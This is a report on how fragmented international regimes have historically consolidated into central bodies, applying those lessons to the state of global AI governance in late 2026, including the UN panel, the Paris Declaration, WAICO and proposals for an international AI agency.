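| Nuclear, 1970 | Spread of the bomb, better US–Soviet relations | United States and Soviet Union | Euratom countries and buyers of American supplies | The IAEA's own | Gained inspections of all declared material in most members |
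| OECD, 1961 | End of recovery work, failed trade talks | United States | Europeans who wanted to keep the trade code | One | Lost the trade code |
| Europe, 1967 | Three executives for the same six states | The six governments | Some High Authority officials | Three | Almost unchanged |
| OSCE, 1995 | End of the Cold War | All members for the offices, United States for the name | Other members, to Russia's plan for legal status | Small offices from 1990 | Gained field missions before 1995, nothing from the new name |
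| Trade, 1995 | Strains inside the GATT | European Community and Canada | United States, over voting and sovereignty | One, on loan | Gained rulings that the loser could not block |
| Finance, 2009 | Failure of Lehman Brothers | G20 leaders | No prominent one | One, small | Gained peer reviews, but no binding powers |

### The problem to be solved

The simplest explanation is that governments create central bodies when they need them. Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, stress two useful properties of such bodies, centralization and independence. Centralization means having a stable structure and staff to manage joint work. Independence means having some freedom to act without fresh instructions from the members. For example, a government may accept an inspector from a neutral agency even if it would turn away one from a rival country.

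Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, turn this idea into conjectures that researchers can test. They expect more centralization when:

- governments cannot tell how others are behaving
- they know too little about the problem itself
- many states take part
- cheating pays so well that the fear of losing future cooperation does not prevent it

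One of their models is the "law merchant", a system in which a central official records how traders have behaved and shares the record with their potential partners. A trader who cheats one partner then risks losing all the others. The International Coffee Organization did something similar when it collected importers' reports of what each exporting country had shipped. The narcotics board, which checks governments' trade reports, also fits the model.

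Governments should need much less central authority where nobody gains from cheating. Thompson and Snidal explain in *International organization* that once states have agreed on a common standard, they usually want to follow it. This explanation fits the ITU's technical standards better than its work on radio frequencies, which governments compete for.

Koremenos and her co-authors also expect governments that are unsure about the future to keep vetoes or escape clauses, even as they centralize information. The OECD and the Financial Stability Board both appear to fit this pattern. Their staff study the world economy for everyone, but the members keep control of decisions.

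Biological weapons are the hardest case for this explanation. A secret programme is easy to hide, the temptation to cheat may be strong, and most countries belong to the convention, yet it has no inspectors. The American negotiator argued in 2001 that inspectors would find little. That is a fair point, but it means that need alone does not produce a central body. Governments must also believe that the body could meet the need without unacceptable drawbacks. Koremenos and colleagues think centralization may stay low overall because governments fear wasteful bureaucracies and agencies that expand their own powers.

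The explanation also accounts poorly for timing. Radio and telegraph rules overlapped for years before 1932, and the gaps between the drug treaties were obvious by 1930. Koremenos and her co-authors set aside the bargaining between governments to study its results, so their conjectures cannot explain who delayed a merger or what changed their minds.

In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, Vabulas and Snidal (2014) argue that informal bodies can replace formal ones when states want flexibility, speed, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. Roger instead explains the use of informal bodies by domestic politics and the independence of officials. Leaders founded the Financial Stability Board quickly and without a treaty, which is consistent with both accounts.

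### Shocks

In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) writes that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis", citing the League of Nations, the United Nations and the IAEA. Milner's *Globalization, Development, and International Institutions* summarizes a related argument by the political scientist John Ikenberry. In the settlement after a major war, a state that has come out much stronger than the others can reassure them by accepting common rules itself. Milner finds the evidence for this mixed, since the IMF and the World Bank have done little to restrain their richest members.

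Of the nine consolidations, only those in health, European security and finance clearly followed a shock. A shock may have helped in two more. The Second World War led officials to review the drug treaties, and the Soviet Union began to support nuclear safeguards some months after the Cuban missile crisis. The other four, which produced the ITU, the OECD, the merged European executives and the WTO, followed no obvious shock. Consolidation therefore does not require a crisis, although Chesterman could reply that most of these changes were smaller than the founding of the UN. He also acknowledges that governments sometimes act quickly without a crisis, as they did in the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

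Shocks have also often failed to produce a central body. After the First World War, attempted mergers in telecommunications and health failed. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted, and the Korean War led to a plan for a European army, which France voted down. The anthrax letters of 2001 did not advance the biological weapons protocol.

The form of the new bodies is more revealing. All four consolidations that happened without a shock rested on a new treaty, but of the three that clearly followed a shock, only the WHO did. These numbers are tiny, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Leaders can set up offices or rename a forum at a summit while the alarm lasts, whereas a treaty needs ratification, and by then the alarm may have passed. The WHO had the advantage of being created while governments were building the whole UN system.

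Shocks may do more to create organizations than to merge them. Thompson and Snidal count about 50 formal organizations before the interwar period, about 80 at its end, and over 200 by the 1970s. But much of the later increase came long after 1945, so the Second World War cannot explain all of it.

### Power

Strong states can bring others into a body that those others would have preferred not to exist. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, calls this "go-it-alone power". A country may join voluntarily and remain a member, even though it preferred the old arrangement, because staying out would be worse still. The strong states can bring this about without threats if they would be better off going ahead without that country.

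Of the nine cases, the founding of the WTO fits Gruber's argument most closely, because the United States and Europe planned to leave the old GATT. Milner reports that, in several economic models, rich countries gained disproportionately from the Uruguay Round and some developing countries lost income, at least in the short run. She also thinks developing countries do better in joint negotiations than they would bargaining one at a time with the largest economies. Both points are consistent with Gruber's argument.

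Milner's trade figures also help explain why resistance was difficult. In 2003 the 100 largest developing countries together supplied 29 per cent of world exports, while the United States, the European Union and Japan supplied 31.5 per cent. All 100 countries would have had to stay united to have nearly as much weight in trade as those three.

The nuclear case is similar, because countries that wanted American reactors and fuel had to accept IAEA inspectors. But in the OECD, the Europeans wanted the United States as a member, so it could demand a weaker treaty by threatening to stay out. A state can impose terms on others when it can manage without them, but it can also use their need for its membership to weaken the terms.

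Even the United States could not stop the Single Convention on drugs or persuade the French parliament to accept a European army. It sponsored some of the nine consolidations and was the main resister in others. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance welcomes the book's account of why states join institutions but disagrees with its explanation for the growing number and strength of those institutions. The cases support that judgment, because power explains who joined and on what terms better than it explains why anyone proposed a central body.

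### Spillover or bargains

The idea of spillover comes from Ernst Haas, an American political scientist who studied the Coal and Steel Community. He argued that once cooperation succeeds in one field, interest groups and international officials press for it in neighbouring fields. Andrew Moravcsik, a later scholar of European integration, argued that governments stayed in charge. He saw each major treaty as a bargain between national interests, mostly economic ones, and argued that governments gave powers to common bodies to hold one another to their promises.

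The European record contains evidence for both Haas's account and Moravcsik's. No government had proposed the Court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 on the force of Community law, which fit the growth from within that Haas would expect. But governments decided when to sign each treaty, and France stopped the Council's move to majority voting by staying away from its meetings. Moravcsik's account better explains the treaties, while Haas's better explains what happened between them.

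International officials also tried to lead in other fields. They could speed up an agreement that governments wanted, but they rarely got one that governments opposed. Boulanger's unofficial draft of 1930 became the basis of the telecommunications convention, and Arthur Dunkel's draft of 1991 became the basis of the Uruguay Round agreements. In both cases governments had already asked for an agreement but had no text. Leon Steinig's plan for an international opium monopoly failed because drug companies and their governments did not want it, and the High Authority failed to get coal quotas for much the same reason.

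Spillover can also weaken as it spreads. In 1971, governments extended drug control to substances such as amphetamines and gave the work to the existing board, but under weaker rules. Thompson and Snidal write that the theory ultimately had limited impact, although its ideas survive in current debates.

### Habit and cost

Governments seldom start from nothing. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2014), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book about institutions in world commerce, describe a sequence of four choices:

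1. Use the institution that already handles the problem.
2. Select a different existing one.
3. Change the rules of an existing one.
4. Create a new one.

They assume that governments have limited time and information and therefore consider the riskier choices only after the easier ones have disappointed them. *International institutional choice*, an earlier chapter, adds that the worse the existing institutions suit the problem, the more likely governments are to try a demanding option.

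Trade follows this sequence quite closely. Governments used the GATT for decades, changed it through the codes of the 1970s, and created the WTO when further amendment looked almost impossible. They also selected among existing institutions. Koremenos and her co-authors point out that the World Intellectual Property Organization was the obvious place for patent rules, but the countries with the most patents moved the subject to the trade talks because they expected better enforcement there.

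Some kind of secretariat already existed in all nine cases, which supports the idea that governments build on what they have. But a secretariat is not sufficient, since UNEP and many environmental treaties have one too. It matters more whether the merging bodies share staff, as the telegraph and radio unions did and the Pan American health bureau did not.

The Financial Stability Forum is harder to fit into the sequence. Abbott and Faude (2020) ask in *Low-Cost Institutions* why governments created it in 1999 when the IMF, the World Bank and the OECD were all available. They ask the same about the Proliferation Security Initiative of 2003, an informal partnership against shipments of weapons of mass destruction. Its founders chose not to amend the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, even though this left them without authority to stop such shipments on the high seas. Part of the answer,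 as the title suggests, is that a new forum with no treaty can be easier to create than an old organization with many members is to change, so governments do not always treat creating one as a last resort.

### Reasons to keep several bodies

A regime complex can also survive because it works well enough. The political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that separate climate institutions can adopt rules that suit different parts of the problem, and can revise them without waiting for every government to agree. Cihon and colleagues cite the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. Some researchers credit it with getting voluntary commitments from participants that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind, while the main UN talks were stalled.

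Centralization also makes failure more damaging. If one body handles everything and fails, little remains to take its place, whereas a set of separate bodies fails completely only if they all do. A strong central body can also discourage work elsewhere. Cihon and colleagues cite research showing that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with WTO rules.

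But separate bodies can work against each other for a long time. From 1987, governments used the ozone treaty to encourage a switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost thirty years to amend the treaty and start phasing those chemicals down.

Sometimes states keep a regime divided on purpose. Julia Morse and Robert Keohane call it "competitive regime creation" when dissatisfied states set up a new institution to challenge the rules of an old one. Guey and colleagues apply the idea to China's proposal for an AI organization. In an older example, developing countries created the UN Conference on Trade and Development because they thought the IMF, the World Bank and the GATT favoured rich countries. Thompson and Snidal consider its success mixed. A central body that serves one group of states may therefore give the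 others a reason to leave it or build their own.

### Breadth against depth

Every international agreement involves a choice between wide membership and demanding rules. Cihon and colleagues think this choice is especially hard for a central body because people want it to have both.

Koremenos and her co-authors show why neither breadth nor depth is always the right choice. When cheating is the main worry, they recommend a smaller group. They cite work by George Downs and David Rocke on this problem. If a third state joins two reliable partners and then breaks the treaty, the partners may have to suspend cooperation with each other to punish it, and can end up worse off than before it joined. When the main dispute is over who gains, a larger group may help, because it allows more trades between members. A regime with both problems needs a small group to deal with the first and a large one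 to deal with the second. One solution is to keep the group small and add more subjects, so that a state that loses on one can gain on another. But each new subject makes the talks longer and gives some government another chance to hold up the whole deal.

The founders of the OECD and the drafters of the Single Convention gave up stricter rules to get broader membership. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community and the five governments that began Schengen chose stricter rules among fewer members, then admitted others later. Several regimes partly avoided this trade-off. The ITU made some regulations optional, the WHO let members opt out, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempted five nuclear powers from its strictest duties.

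The WTO came closest to combining wide membership with firm rules. It had more members than the early GATT, and its rules were much firmer. Creating it took more than seven years of talks, a huge package of subjects, and pressure from the two largest markets. Members have since struggled to agree on anything new.

A regime that starts broad can deepen later. Chesterman notes that governments deliberately began human rights law with commitments that were wider than they were deep. Cihon and colleagues observe that the trade and ozone regimes gained members and obligations over time. They also suggest starting with a "critical mass" of the states that matter most. This should work best where a few countries control something everyone else needs, as nuclear suppliers once did.

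### How long it took

The nine cases took 10 (finance), 13, 15, 15, 20, 26, 41, 47 and 49 (drug control) years to go from the first loose arrangement to consolidation. The median is 20 years. The mean is higher, at about 26, because three cases took more than 40 years.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of dates. The next table compares the main set with two reasonable alternatives.

| Regime | Main dates | Lag in years | Shorter version | Longer version |
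|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 1906–1932 | 26 | 26 | 67, from the first telegraph convention in 1865 |
| Health | 1907–1948 | 41 | 25, from the 1923 deal between Paris and the League | 97, from the first sanitary conference in 1851 |
| Drugs | 1912–1961 | 49 | 49 | 59, from the Shanghai meeting of 1909 to the single board of 1968 |
| Nuclear | 1955–1970 | 15 | 2, to the IAEA's Statute in 1957 | 15 |
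| OECD | 1948–1961 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Europe | 1952–1967 | 15 | 10, from the Rome treaties of 1957 | 57, to the single legal personality of 2009 |
| OSCE | 1975–1995 | 20 | 15, to the first permanent offices in 1990 | 20 |
| Trade | 1948–1995 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Finance | 1999–2009 | 10 | 10 | 35, from the Basel Committee of 1974 |
| **Median** | | **20** | **15** | **47** |

The main dates use the signing of the telecommunications convention and the adoption of the Single Convention. Counting to their entry into force instead lengthens the lags to 28 and 52 years, but the median stays at 20 years because both lags were already above it.

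Governments spent most of these years living with the loose arrangement rather than negotiating its replacement. Once they began negotiating in earnest, they drafted and signed the WHO's constitution in less than five months and the OECD's convention in about a year. The Single Convention took much longer, almost 13 years from the first proposal to adoption.

The median also leaves out every regime that has not consolidated. As of 2026, biological weapons have gone without a central organization for 54 years (since the 1972 convention), the internet for 28 (since the founding of ICANN), the environment for 54 (since the founding of UNEP) and export controls for 51 (since the first meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group). Including these four makes 13 regimes, so the median is the seventh-shortest lag. Only six of the 13 consolidated in less than 28 years. The seventh would be the internet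 if governments centralized it before 2039, and otherwise health, which took 41 years. The median for all 13 is therefore between 28 and 41 years, though the regimes are not a random sample, and a different selection could give a different answer.

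## International AI governance at the end of 2026

No single organization is in charge of AI. Governments have set up a scientific panel and a yearly conference at the UN, adopted non-binding principles at the OECD, and opened a European-led treaty for signature. They have also held a series of summits and linked their testing institutes in a network. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). None of these arrangements ranks above the others, so they form a regime complex.

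Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg (2025) coded more than a hundred institutions for *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence*. They found no hierarchy among the institutions, a concentration in Europe and little division of labour, according to Guey and colleagues, who build on their work. The 2025 paper's mapping ended before the newest bodies appeared.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by resolution, so no government had to ratify anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and review the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not prescribe policies. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for all UN members that cannot make binding decisions.

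The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. Secretary-General António Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI, a network for training and technical help, a child safety pledge and a project on AI's environmental effects at the meeting. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the UN a leading force in AI governance. They work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had itself proposed an international panel. Their claim is more convincing for principles than for rules. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to find money and support for the new projects.

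UNESCO, the UN's culture agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 that is also non-binding. Military AI has a separate forum, a group of government experts under a UN arms convention. In November 2026 governments gave the experts two years to draft rules on autonomous weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026).

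### A small merger at the OECD

The OECD's members adopted their AI principles in 2019. A year later, Canada, France and 13 other founders launched the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) to run joint research projects. They described it as a group committed to human rights and shared democratic values. In July 2024 the OECD absorbed the partnership, which kept its name. It then included 44 countries, some of them outside the OECD, such as Brazil, India and Serbia.

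GPAI's merger with the OECD was a minor consolidation. The OECD had hosted GPAI's secretariat from the beginning, which made the merger easy, just as shared secretariats had for the telegraph and radio unions and the two drug boards. The merger needed no new treaty and gave the OECD no new power over its members, and the OECD's AI principles are still voluntary.

### Codes, a treaty and summits

The G7 launched its Hiroshima process in 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code covers matters such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. Since 2025, companies have been able to file public reports on their practices with the OECD. The process relies on these self-reports and has no outside evaluations like those of the Financial Action Task Force.

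The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general duties and institutions first and leaves detailed obligations to later protocols. This one requires governments to ensure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom over how they deal with private companies, and they can exempt national security. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States was among the first to sign. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

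The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025. India hosted the next summit a year later. The series has no secretariat, so each host sets the agenda and supplies the staff, much as hosts did for the follow-up meetings of the CSCE before 1990.

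The summits led governments to create national institutes for testing AI models. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU linked their institutes as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests to find out why two laboratories may get different results from the same model. They can't approve or ban a model through the network, and any legal power to do so has to come from national law.

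### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine heads of state or government and nine company chiefs signed a declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China and Germany did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

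The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three sets of commitments:

- **Evaluation.** The signatories will build a common framework for testing the most advanced models and managing their risks, including misuse in cyberattacks and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
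- **Responsibility.** They will ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with independent checks. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will also install ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use.
- **Warnings.** Governments and companies will share information on serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

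Some of these promises are more definite than others. The promise on shutdown mechanisms is fairly specific and extends to models that the public never sees. But developers will support outside evaluation only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which lets a company argue that it already does enough. On incidents, the signatories agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

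If the British institute found that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid, Britain would publish the parts of the result that are safe to release, in a format that Japan or Canada could compare with its own tests. It might also warn them through an existing cybersecurity channel. But the signatories created no body that could order the developer to hold the model back, set no deadlines, and appointed nobody to check whether they keep their promises.

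Before governments can share incident reports, they also have to collect them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries exchange risk information across borders and practise for emergencies.

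Separately, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel links the two countries that have the leading AI companies, and it needs no treaty. But it leaves out all other countries, and either side can stop using it when relations worsen and the channel would matter most.

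### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). For almost a year, it had little more than a name, a host city and a statement of purpose. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of other governments signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026.

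The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. The agreement also sets out its functions, structure, decision-making procedures and membership rules, according to the state broadcaster CCTV News, which lists three priorities:

1. Help developing countries benefit from AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
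2. Match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encourage shared open-source projects.
3. Support the UN's work on AI, including the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

CCTV News adds that membership will not place unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. Neither official description mentions inspections, binding safety standards or penalties, so WAICO looks more like an aid and technology forum than a regulator. At the conference after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). These pledges are China's and do not show what WAICO's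 own budget will be.

### Who joined and who stayed out

The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), which is based on a Reuters report. Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Ethiopia were among them. Eight more countries signed at ceremonies on 30 and 31 July, CCTV News reported: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members.

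None of the countries named in these reports belongs to the G7 or the EU. With China added, the regional count comes to exactly 29, so the original signatories cannot include the United States, Britain or any EU country. WAICO is open to every state, so these governments probably chose not to join.

Before the signing, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would attract mostly developing countries, set no political conditions for joining, and share few members with GPAI. The first prediction was right, and the variety of governments that signed is consistent with the second. The third also seems broadly right, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both, so governments do not have to choose between them.

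It is less clear whether WAICO will compete with the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of a 2023 Chinese initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China says WAICO will support the UN. But WAICO has a separate treaty and headquarters, and it emphasizes sovereignty and development, while the UN emphasizes human rights. Guey and colleagues think WAICO will mainly help developing countries form common positions to take to larger forums. That is plausible for the smaller members, but China, as founder and host, will have a good deal of influence over those positions.

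### Progress towards entry into force

Xinhua announced the creation of WAICO in July, but signing an agreement does not bring it into force. China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and the country's foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify. On 18 November the Russian news site Vesti reported that Russia's government had accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China.

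Neither government's announcement gives the number of acceptances needed. On 9 November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman still spoke of preparing to establish the organization and getting it into operation (Xinhua). WAICO may move faster than the WHO did if it needs few acceptances, since its members have accepted few duties that their parliaments might object to.

### Fifteen cases on one scale

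In June 2026, Guey and colleagues gave each of 15 AI instruments and bodies a formalization score out of five, based on organizational features such as a charter or a budget. The table shows these scores.

| Score | Instruments and bodies |
|---|---|
| 5 | EU AI Act |
| 4 | OECD principles, GPAI, Council of Europe convention |
| 3 | UNESCO recommendation, UN panel and Dialogue, G7 Hiroshima process, testing network |
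| 2 | Bletchley and Seoul summits, African Union strategy, guide by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations |
| 1 | WAICO, China's 2023 initiative, statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies |

WAICO's score is out of date because it was assigned a month before the agreement was signed. The agreement has since given WAICO a charter, decision-making rules and a defined membership, so it would now score about 3. A secretariat and a budget would raise that to 5, above the OECD principles and level with the EU's AI Act. But unlike the EU, which can fine companies that break its law, WAICO has no known power to compel anyone. The table also lists GPAI and the OECD principles separately, although the OECD has run both since 2024.

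A second score measures what each body emphasizes. The researchers rated each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, added the ratings for sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. All eight Western and like-minded cases scored below zero. None of them made development its central aim, while six of the other seven cases did.

The formula slightly biases scores upward. A body that gave full weight to all five principles would score +1, because three principles raise the score and two lower it. UNESCO's recommendation scores +1, so its positive score does not show that it puts development ahead of rights. The researchers also judged WAICO by a founding statement but several others by negotiated legal texts, and they did not formally test whether other coders would reach the same scores. The gap between the Western bodies and WAICO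 is wide enough to remain despite these problems, but small differences between scores mean little.

### The four tests

The regime is mostly voluntary, and the EU's AI Act is the main exception. It also applies to foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so its influence reaches beyond the 27 members, but other governments have no say in it.

Membership is also split between the United States and China. The United States belongs to the OECD and the G7 and helped found the testing network, while China belongs to none of them and leads WAICO. The two countries meet at the UN, at the summits and in their own dialogue, but none of the decisions made there so far are binding.

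| Test | AI regime as a whole, late 2026 | Where it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No treaty for the whole field | Council of Europe convention, and WAICO's agreement once in force |
| Standing machinery | Several separate secretariats, with summits run by their hosts | OECD, with permanent staff and a budget |
| Authority | Almost entirely voluntary | EU, within its own market |
| Common coverage | Overlapping groups, with the United States and China mostly apart | UN panel and Dialogue, which serve all UN members |

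## Could the AI regime centralize later?

In September 2024 the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed modest institutions for the time being and left a stronger agency for later, in case the risks grew. Governments have since created the scientific panel and the yearly dialogue that came out of this work. Chesterman, who was the advisory body's principal researcher, writes that when governments met that month they did not want anything more ambitious and were even less willing to fund it. The decision to wait was therefore based partly on the level of risk and partly on what governments would pay for.

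Waiting gives governments time to learn about a technology's risks and which rules it needs, but introducing those rules and dealing with the risks becomes harder as the technology matures. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge. In other regimes, though, governments often lived with a loose arrangement for decades even after its faults had become obvious.

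### The price of one body and of many

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues compared the drawbacks of centralizing AI governance with those of keeping many separate bodies. With many bodies, poorer governments and civil society groups can't follow them all, because each one requires travel, reports and staff. Every secretariat also has to find its own machine learning experts. Powerful states can move a subject to whichever forum suits them, and the United States accounts for most of the successful examples.

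Lobbyists need to win over only one institution if a single body governs AI. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic. They acknowledge that dividing the work among several bodies does not guarantee protection, since powerful actors can afford to send people to every forum. A central body may also be slow to adapt, and a very public failure could discredit better proposals that come later.

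They expected AI to be a difficult case. New central regimes tend to make slow progress when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both conditions hold for AI. They therefore suggested regularly monitoring whether the rules of different bodies conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without prompting. Governments could then decide whether to centralize. Monitoring can show that a central body is needed, but it does not give any government a reason to create one.

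Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, returned to the subject in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). He sees room in a fragmented system for institutions to experiment and learn from one another, and offers no single blueprint. Chesterman's main objection is that this account leaves out power. Maas uses the word "we" more than 400 times in some 600 pages, but doesn't explain why the states and companies that hold power would do what he says "we" should.

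In the earlier paper, Cihon and colleagues were more alert to the problem. They warned that centralization might solve the wrong problem if the real obstacle was geopolitical. They noted that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO had American support and may simply have put state power into institutional form.

### Building an agency in steps

Belfield has a plan for reaching an International AI Agency gradually:

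1. National AI institutes test the most advanced models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their network.
3. The AI summits turn the best methods into common safeguards, with a permanent secretariat to keep work going between meetings.
4. Monitors compare what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and try out remote checks.
5. Auditors inspect data centres.

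The first two steps are under way. The third has gone badly, since the summits still have no secretariat and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in 2025.

Belfield would eventually back the agency with a treaty that bars countries from importing the most advanced AI chips unless the agency has certified their regulation. Many steps in the AI supply chain depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

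Chips also make some checks practical. An auditor could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared job, though the auditor would learn nothing about the job itself. If the operator had secretly diverted 1 per cent of its chips and none of them could answer, an auditor who challenged 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors looking for a biological weapons laboratory would have had a much lower chance of success. But the method works only on chips the auditor knows about.

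The plan assumes that computing power will remain the main driver of AI progress. Belfield acknowledges that much better algorithms, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for the plan.

Other researchers would rather improve the existing mix of institutions. Hatz reviewed 43 studies that compare AI with nuclear technology and found arguments in many of them against copying any one organization. Critics of an IAEA for AI commonly object that software is hard to monitor, that private companies dominate the field, and that governments don't agree on the risks as they did after Hiroshima. Several studies therefore combine functions from different models, such as inspections from the IAEA and scientific reviews from the UN's climate panel. Hatz also describes a more hopeful study, in which Mauricio Baker argues that AI may be no harder to verify than nuclear arms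 if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) combines the two approaches. It proposes a treaty under which any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would need audits of its capabilities and of its developer's security and management. The existing network of institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. This would avoid the cost of a new agency, but giving the network that power would be a much bigger step than using it for joint tests.

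### What governments said in late 2026

On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France chaired the meeting and argued that AI was the Council's business because the technology makes it easier to obtain knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

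Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity, cooperation, and equal weight for development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarizes the Chinese position as a call for shared global governance. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) adds that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework.

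China's position sounds more favourable to a central body, but these reports of it mention no inspections or limits that China would accept. China also gives up little by supporting global governance in general terms while the United States rules it out. Russia's position is in practice close to the American one. Its representative said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, and that dialogue should rest on consensus.

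Many smaller countries want stronger international oversight of AI. On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a call for control of frontier models, the most advanced ones. More than 20 countries and the EU signed it. It asks for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) notes that the United States and China did not sign.

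Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that governments should explore a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He also suggested an institution to set common technical standards, modeled on the ITU and the IAEA (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late to call for a halt, given superpower rivalry and the money at stake. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common legal framework.

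At the close of a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister said the summit had heeded the Finnish and Norwegian call. But the summit's call to action urged more investment in AI capacity in developing countries. Guterres has no power to enforce the one-year deadline, and he will leave office long before it arrives.

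### How AI compares with the earlier cases

Five conditions mattered repeatedly in the earlier cases.

| Condition | What earlier cases suggest | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | Not necessary or sufficient, but can speed up bodies that need no treaty | Several agent incidents, with far less visible harm than a war or banking crash |
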